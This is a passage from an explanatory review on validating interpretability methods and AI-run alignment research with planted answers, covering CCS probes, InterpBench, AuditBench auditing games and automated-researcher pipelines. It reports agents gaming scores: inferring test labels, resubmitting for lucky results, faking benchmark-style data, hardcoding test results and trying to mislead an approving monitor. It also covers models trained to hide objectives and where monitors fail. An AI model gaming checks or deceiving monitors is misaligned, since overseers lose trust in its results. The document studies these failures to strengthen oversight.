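On tagged X-rays, the saliency maps for networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for structural similarity to the correct map, which marks only the tag. The maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both kinds of network, so the method that was best at finding the tag was also the most likely to highlight it when the network ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

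They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

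| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users still rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, so the explanations had some effect. But a median rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a defective classifier. A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reached the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. However, a person looking at an explanation can miss a clue it contains.

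### A distractor in place of knowledge

A planted distractor can also reveal what a method finds when nobody tells it what to look for. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2023), aims to read what a language model knows from its activations, without using any correct answers in training:

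1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Rescale the "Yes" group and the "No" group separately, so that a probe can't simply tell them apart by the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the first text a probability p⁺ and the second p⁻, minimizing

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes a probe for giving both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. CCS probes often answered questions accurately, and Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model besides knowledge would meet these conditions.

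Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions meets these conditions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that end in "banana", and the reverse for all others. Its loss would be 0, the same as for a probe that gives the correct answer to every question.

The proof leaves open whether training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues planted a property by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews. CCS probes predicted sentiment well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to about 50%, and many of the probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two standard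 methods that ignore the consistency conditions, principal component analysis and clustering, also found the random word. An ordinary probe trained on correct labels still predicted sentiment well, so the information about sentiment was still there.

Real data would rarely contain such an obvious distractor. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may just have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than representing her beliefs.

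CCS was still accurate on the original prompts, but these experiments remove the main reason for thinking that it was accurate *because* it had found the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the rescaling in step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS then implicitly treats the next most prominent one as knowledge. For film reviews, people can check this against the labels. But CCS was attractive because it might work on questions whose answers people don't know. On those questions, a probe for what most people believe could have just as low a loss as a probe for the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect future unsupervised methods too, since a model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of many different people.

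### Small networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can plant a watermark to test whether a method finds what a network relies on, but they need to plant a whole algorithm to test claims about *how* the network computes its output.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and the next layer averages these marks over the characters so far. The network also has two layers that do nothing but are required by the architecture. An interpretability method should therefore identify the two working layers and leave out the other two.

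Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition to untangle. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary transformers to follow known algorithms. They first decided which part of the network should carry out each step, then trained it as follows:

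- Run the network on one input, but replace the activations of one such part with those from a second input. Make the same swap in the known algorithm. Train the network until both give the same output.
- Swap the activations of a part that has no assigned step. Train the network until this doesn't change the output.

An earlier training method used only the first kind of swap, and Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the planned circuit still affected the output. They used both kinds to produce 86 networks with known circuits.

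They used 16 of these to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference.

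A common alternative is to score a circuit by its *faithfulness*, meaning how well the network still performs when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. This needs no planted answer, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two circuits of the same size can score higher, even when the same search method produced both.

### Language models with a hidden behaviour

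In auditing games, the planted answer is a language model's hidden behaviour. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. This shows that such audits can work, but not how much the interpretability tools helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

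People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how researchers replaced them with AI agents so that the test could be repeated. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model for others to study.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stricter method, KTO, that also used confessions as negative examples.

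The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each target and tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
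| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

An agent could get some behaviours right without ever speaking to the target, by listing common faults such as flattery. The difference from the 35.5% is therefore more informative than the success rate.

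Some tools supplied good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes:

- The agent didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.
- The tool distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.
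- The agent didn't draw the right conclusion. One target cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, but in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools. Showing that a tool helps with auditing therefore requires having an investigator use it and comparing the results with those from other tools. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the evidence.

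Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Anthropic later designed a blind game that can measure this. An auditor, helped by an agent, had to work out which of five models were saboteurs. Three were saboteurs and two were ordinary models. With only five models, someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing all three.

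### Whether planted answers resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted answer may be easier to find than a natural one, or may have a different form inside the model. Researchers who train a model in a natural way can't be sure it learned the intended answer, but forcing it to learn that answer may produce an unnatural model.

There is good evidence that planted behaviours can be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after narrow finetuning. The changes in activations clearly reflected the training material, even on unrelated text, and obscured the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the finetuning data. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on invented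 documents with milder training against confession, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stricter kind. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is.

Planting can also make a test unfairly hard. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap gave the right output. This may have disadvantaged methods that rely on gradients, including the one that lost to ACDC. In other cases, the planted answer may be missing. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to have. A model trained to repeat something false may just be repeating it, so a lie detector that finds no lie could be right.

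Planting a behaviour can also have side effects. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), models with AuditBench behaviours began treating invented organizations such as "Orrenhaus Labs" as real. Doing the first stage of training on the base model, before it became a chatbot, reduced this effect by 30 to 46 percentage points.

Yang and Kim, however, argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Some planted models also behave much like natural ones. When Gupta and colleagues disabled the parts that ACDC had rejected, their trained networks' accuracy tracked that of naturally trained networks more closely than compiled networks' accuracy did. Some planted behaviours are also hard to find. On the hardest group in AuditBench, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

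Finding a planted answer is therefore weak evidence that a method works on natural ones, especially if researchers planted it in only one way. Failing to find one is stronger evidence that a method doesn't work, provided that another method can find the answer in the same model. CCS's failure meets that standard because an ordinary probe could still read the sentiment from the same activations. Attention weights are a less direct case because, although the network must have used the planted words, the rationale models that found them were separate networks. The failure of gradient-based circuit searches is less clear, and one such method did about as well as ACDC.

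### What a program can plant and score

Programs can already do most of the planting. A script can flip labels and add watermarks, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs behind InterpBench. InterpBench's main networks each took about one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. Language models wrote the sample conversations for AuditBench and 40,000 invented documents per behaviour. The same approach can test AI reviewers by giving them research proposals with planted flaws.

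A program can also check whether a model uses the planted answer, as Adebayo and colleagues did by adding the tag to new X-rays. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures how natural a planted model looks. In the ideal case, a classifier distinguishes the model's reasoning from the original model's with only 50% accuracy, and the changes in its activations contain no words that reveal the behaviour. This assumes that a model with a real fault would closely resemble one without it, which nobody has established.

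Scoring is simple when the answer is a region of an image or a list of connections, but harder when it is a description. One AuditBench model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. A judge has to decide whether such a guess is close enough. Circuits have a similar problem, because a scorer that accepts only one explanation would mark equally good ones wrong. Comparing an agent's explanation with one written by people doesn't solve this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent that analysed circuits seemed to do about as well as human experts by that measure, but a closer look showed that the agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation.

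People still have to decide what to plant. A program could have added random words to the film reviews and found that CCS followed them. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a more realistic distractor, so they added Alice's opinion, which is more telling than a random word because it looks like knowledge and belongs to somebody else.

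## Running established checks automatically on AI-produced research

A script can run part of every check described so far. When AI agents test hundreds of methods in a few days, these scripts have to run one after another on each result. Two Anthropic studies from April and August 2026 did much of this.

### A pipeline, cheapest step first

A program that runs the cheapest checks first can discard many false results before it spends money on large training runs or uses up hidden test data.

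| Step | What the program needs | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the claim and method | The claim, the code and the choice of score, saved before any results | The code matches the description, and neither changes afterwards |
| 2. Rerun with new seeds | The data and enough computing time for several runs | The average gain over the new runs is clearly above zero, without counting the original run |
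| 3. Run null models | A way to remove the claimed property, such as random weights or shuffled labels | The real score beats nearly all the null scores |
| 4. Run a baseline library | Existing methods, with the same data, tuning and computing time | The new method beats the baseline that did best on validation data |
| 5. Test on hidden data | Data that the agent has never seen or been scored on | Most of the gain remains |
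| 6. Test at another scale | A larger model and the means to train it | The gain is still larger than the noise |

Testing a claimed defence also requires an adaptive attack, and testing an interpretability method requires a case with a planted answer. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), tools for scoring whether an agent has completed a task are mature, but tools for checking whether its results are sound are much newer and need more testing.

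Freezing takes almost no effort, but the program also has to record which run produced each reported number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A script that only looks for the number in the agent's files therefore accepts almost all of these numbers. A program that traced each number to its source was much more reliable when it certified a claim. However, most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable too, so a failed trace only justifies checking the claim again.

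Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns interpretability research and tested it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of software problems such as missing packages. In one case, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit. The rerun gave 0.72 because the original analysis had used only some of the examples, a discrepancy that a program would have missed if it rejected only results that got worse.

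Null models can test the research agent as well as its methods. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to be answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent ran 100 times on each dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. A "yes" passed if the answers on the real data averaged significantly above 50 and overlapped with the answers on the shuffled data by less than 20%.

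Five datasets passed. On five others the agent's average answer was below 50, so a single "yes" would have been due to chance. On the last dataset the average was 55.8, significantly above 50, but the overlap was 28%. Repeating the analysis on the real data alone would not have revealed that problem.

In comparisons with baselines, giving every method equal computing time can matter more than anything else. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined their own program for building prediction models, which had seemed to beat two established rivals on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But the program had chosen its best model using the test data, and it typically ran for 120 seconds when the limit was 60. After they fixed both faults and reran 143 of the datasets, its share of wins there fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a significant lead over either rival. Choosing on the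 test data explained about 5 points of the drop, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest. The pipeline should therefore enforce the time limit itself, because some methods will otherwise overrun it.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Weak-to-strong supervision* means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

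PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

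The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned it into a validation set. Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

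Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic describes this idea as the most effective one, but the full report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78.)

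Their explanation is that the model's preferences on production data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they had the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular models and datasets. A single trial can't show which explanation is right, but the method had not yet worked at the scale where Anthropic would use it.

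### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tasks hard to cheat on. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't succeed by judging difficulty alone. The agents still found several shortcuts:

- choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct;
- working out which model had written a piece of code, and judging the code by that model's record;
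- training with many random seeds, keeping the luckiest result and building on it;
- inferring test labels from changes in the reported score;
- running the code to see whether it worked, without using the teacher or the student.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks that exploited the scoring system only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

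Some of the methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on out-of-distribution tests in mathematics and coding. The new mathematics problems came from a different source, but a shortcut such as picking the most common answer can work on both the original and new problems.

A null model, here a student trained on shuffled teacher labels, could have caught some of the problems that testing on the new data missed. If that student scores as well as one trained on the real labels, the method isn't using the teacher. This test would flag both picking the most common answer and running the code. It would also flag legitimate methods that draw out the strong model's existing knowledge, so a person would have to decide which flagged methods to allow.

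### Stricter safeguards for ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job with more safeguards in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models to stop showing a particular fault, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. All ten faults already had public benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research is more dangerous where success is hard to judge, because errors can go unnoticed.

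For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. A method that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 0.64 of the gap on one and 0.25 on the other scores √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4, while a method that closes 0.9 on one and 0 on the other scores 0.

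Each method went through these steps:

1. The agent wrote a short paper that described the method, the data and the reasons why it might work. The system froze the paper before training, so the agent couldn't change the explanation to fit the results.
2. One AI monitor read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another rejected it if it didn't match the paper.
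3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agent never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked access to a held-out benchmark.
4. The evaluator disqualified the model if it had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on the held-out benchmark, on larger models, and with Petri, an automated auditing program that generates new conversations to provoke the fault. Another AI monitor checked the agents' transcripts for cheating.

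The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost every comparison using Petri showed improvement. The methods also outscored the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers, but they had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't revise after seeing results.

### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

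The agents' best score in that comparison was the highest of about 150. As Chen and colleagues point out, this biases it upward, just as taking the highest test score did when Kantamneni and Engels compared SAE probes with baselines. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary independently around the true value μ with standard deviation σ, the highest score averages about

μ + 2.65σ.

If all 150 methods really close 40% of the gap and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will average 40 + 2.65 × 3, or about 48%. If a program then retests the winner with new seeds and new questions, its new score will average 40%.

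The bias is smaller if the methods really differ, because the winner is then more likely to have won because it is better. If the true values are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 9 points, luck adds only 2.65 × 3² / √(9² + 3²), or about 2.5 points, to the winning score.

The bias in the winner's score also shrinks when all the methods answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every score together and doesn't help any one method win. Zhang and Zhao measured a bias of at most 0.27 accuracy points in their searches, about a fifth of what they had predicted from the noise in each score. Since a formula can overestimate the bias several times over, a program should measure it by retesting the winner.

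Chen and colleagues used scores on the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test with Petri, so the benchmark served as validation data for that choice. In the main experiments, the Petri scores are cleaner evidence because nobody had used them to select anything.

### What the safeguards could and could not catch

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen paper | An explanation invented after the results | A bad method with an honest description |
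| Code monitors | Forbidden data, or code that doesn't match the paper | Benchmark-like data disguised as generic examples |
| Held-out benchmark | A method that works only on the benchmarks it was tuned on | Failures with a different cause |
| Capability check | A collapse in one of three general skills | Moderate losses, and losses in other skills |
| Petri audit | Improvement limited to the benchmarks' format | Faults that the auditing model doesn't provoke or recognize |
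| Transcript monitor | Cheating that shows in an agent's reasoning or actions | Cheating that an agent hides well |

The transcript monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which exploits the bias described above. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some trajectories did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

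The true rate of cheating could be higher. If the monitor catches only 60% of cases, for example, the true rate is 4%. Researchers could estimate how much the monitor misses by planting cheating in some transcripts and counting how many of them it flags. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

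With 200 to 300 questions per skill, the capability check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Models therefore passed even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and arithmetic fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Halving that detection threshold would take about four times as many questions. But both models answer the same questions, so a program could also compare them question by question, which usually detects smaller drops without adding questions.

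### When agents optimize against a known check

A check loses some of its value once agents can optimize against it. To show this, Chen and colleagues had a team improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, which the team had not used, and made the model worse on a third, also unused (−11.9%).

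Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their gains hardly carried over to other benchmarks either. A method can easily score well on such a benchmark by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls this an inversion, where the method with the higher overall score is worse because it gained that score by damaging something that matters.

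Adding a check for the damage helps, but agents can produce models that only just pass it. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Its refusal rating was also higher than the untrained model's, and it passed only because the lower end of the rating's confidence interval just touched the limit. When agents submit hundreds of models, some will pass such a check by luck, just as some will score highly by luck. Retesting the winner on new harmless requests would show whether it passed by luck.

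An audit that the agents haven't optimized against can show when improving the score they were optimizing stops being useful. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods from different positions on the leaderboard for deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, although four methods on each of two faults are too few to show a general pattern.

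Petri could not serve as an independent check when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose the data. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This shows that Sonnet 5 could improve a known score on a production-grade model, but an independent audit would still have to confirm that the model is safer.

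### Hiding the test and limiting the feedback

Agents need some feedback to make progress, but perhaps not much. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop models for eight datasets while seeing only a validation score, and found little overfitting. When they gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on hidden data.

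Bertran and colleagues' results probably differ from Wen and colleagues' experience because the conditions were different. Bertran and colleagues normally asked their agents only to try a range of approaches, and their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which research agents' medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when their final entry was chosen by test score instead of validation score. It attributes the gap to gaming and repeated use of the validation data, though choosing by test score also favors entries that scored well by chance.

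Bertran and colleagues also replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the agent's latest model beats its previous best. The agents did as well as before or slightly better. So little feedback limits how closely a model can fit the test. With 50 submissions, only about 14 million possible histories lead to a seventh improvement. For a validation set of 5,000 examples, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy of each successive best model is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, with a tighter bound for earlier improvements.

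Another of their tests needs no hidden data. A program summarizes the winning method in at most 128 tokens and gives the summary to a new agent, which has the training data but not the validation data. The new agent can reproduce a good general method from such a summary, but not a model that has memorized thousands of validation answers. The test flagged all 38 overfitted models and only 6 of the other 64. It might not catch a shortcut like choosing the most common answer, because the summary has room to describe it.

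Tests can also change over time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use a language model to analyse data fix their procedure in advance, then confirm the result on the next suitable model released. Nobody can tune a procedure to a model that doesn't exist yet. This reduced false results but didn't eliminate them. With four of the six models released later, at least one procedure still gave a misleading result, because new models resemble old ones, just as new mathematics problems can share a shortcut with old ones.

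Each decision based on a hidden test's results reveals some information about the test. That is a reason to run it late in the pipeline, even if it takes little compute, and to replace it after using it to help choose a few winners.

### What people supplied

The agents in both studies worked without much guidance on methods. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a vague starting direction improved results considerably, but agents without one still reached almost three times the human PGR. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups performed about equally well.

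People did much more of the work on the tests. Chen and colleagues chose the faults and the models, wrote the rules that the monitors enforced, and decided which skills a method must not damage. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the labels were right and the questions provoked the intended fault. They also chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same cause in a new setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are both deception but have different causes, so a method that fixes one may not fix the other.

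The researchers added the check for excessive refusals before the week-long runs because they expected agents to exploit refusals. In the weak-to-strong study, however, people recognized the shortcuts only after agents had used them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. When a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it, the agents have no score to improve and the pipeline has no test to run.

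## How well AI reviewers notice flawed or missing controls

A script can run any control on its list, but it takes a reviewer to notice that the right one is missing. For the medical question-answering probes described earlier, a script would have recorded the label shuffle as present and passed, although it was the wrong control for the study's conclusion. If AI systems are to review the designs of other AI systems, researchers need to know how often the reviewers catch this kind of mistake.

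### Pairs of designs that differ by one flaw

To find out, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, planted flaws in experiments from 981 highly rated papers at three leading machine learning conferences. They built each test item in four steps:

1. A language model extracted an experiment from a paper and rewrote it as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long.
2. It planned a methodological flaw and made a small edit to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text.
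3. Further model calls rejected pairs in which the edit didn't change the experiment, needed the original paper to detect, or left clues such as unnatural wording.
4. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had found easy, which left 1,858.

They sorted the flaws into eight categories:

- *Confounded comparison* (20.5% of the pairs): something else changes along with the method under test.
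- *Blocked mechanism*: the set-up removes the situation in which the method would help.
- *Measurement mismatch*: the metric or baseline doesn't fit the claim, even if the program computes it correctly.
- *Unfair comparison*: one method gets more tuning, more information or a kinder scoring rule.
- *Unmet theoretical prerequisite* (7.8%): the experiment relies on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold.
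- *Data leakage* (2.8%): the method uses information it shouldn't have, such as test labels.
- *Degenerate comparison* and *circular evaluation*: the design more or less settles the outcome in advance.

A practice pair for human validators included a design that used the test set to choose settings, which inflates the reported accuracy. The pair also included a decoy, a phrase about "following established best practices" that sounded rigorous but changed nothing.

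Many flaws are harder to spot because they look like controls. Suppose a researcher tests whether a bird classifier works well when it first detects ten named features, such as beak shape, and then combines them with a simple formula. The baseline predicts the answer directly from 512 numbers describing the photograph. A tampered version of the design limits the baseline to the number of parameters in the formula and gives fairness as the reason. The formula has 11 parameters, one for each feature plus a constant, so the baseline can't give each of its 512 inputs a separate weight. The new method would probably win whether or not the named features help. A fair comparison would also count the parameters used to detect the features.

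Each model saw both designs and picked the one it judged sounder, then did the same with the order reversed. A pair counted as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored about 78% and 79%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Counting them as errors would lower it to 73.5%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

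Some of the errors come from the answer key. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the other pairs, the checkers considered the edit defensible or a matter of trade-offs. A reviewer that solved every valid pair and guessed on the rest would score 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25, or about 90%, so the best models are closer to the practical maximum than 78% suggests. Removing easy pairs also lowers the scores.

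But real reviewers rarely get a sound version to compare with the flawed one. When models rated each design separately from 0 to 100, the best model, Opus 5, scored the original above the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than when it saw both designs, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

### Why models prefer the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where they had chosen the tampered design, and found several recurring errors:

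- *Treating detail as rigour.* One model noticed that a design leaked some supervision but preferred it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed".
- *Treating common practice as validity.* A model favoured a design because it followed the usual approach in its field.
- *Repeating the design's own justification*, as a reviewer might do with the bird classifier's promise of fairness.
- *Giving too little weight to the decisive flaw.* The model criticized both designs but didn't work out which problem undermined the conclusion.
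- *Contradicting itself.* With the original first, one model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag. With the order reversed, it praised the same exclusion.
- *Misapplying a sound principle*, or relying on a false memory of the original paper.

The models were often able to find the flaw. In 8,781 cases where a model chose the right design in only one order of presentation, another model checked the reasoning behind the correct answer. In 85.5% of these cases, that reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. Telling models that one design contained a flaw improved their accuracy on a harder subset of 896 pairs, and naming the flaw's category helped even more. Giving them separate written reviews of each design also helped, even though the reviews didn't reveal that anyone had tampered with a design.

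This suggests that AI reviewers could easily be improved by telling them to look for a specific kind of flaw. But the benchmark can't be used to measure how many false alarms such an instruction would cause, because every pair in it contains a flaw. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured false alarms on short computer programs. All the programs had passed a set of visible tests, and a hidden set determined which were defective. Adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the share of defective programs the reviewer flagged by 30.9 percentage points and the share of correct programs it flagged by 20.7 points.

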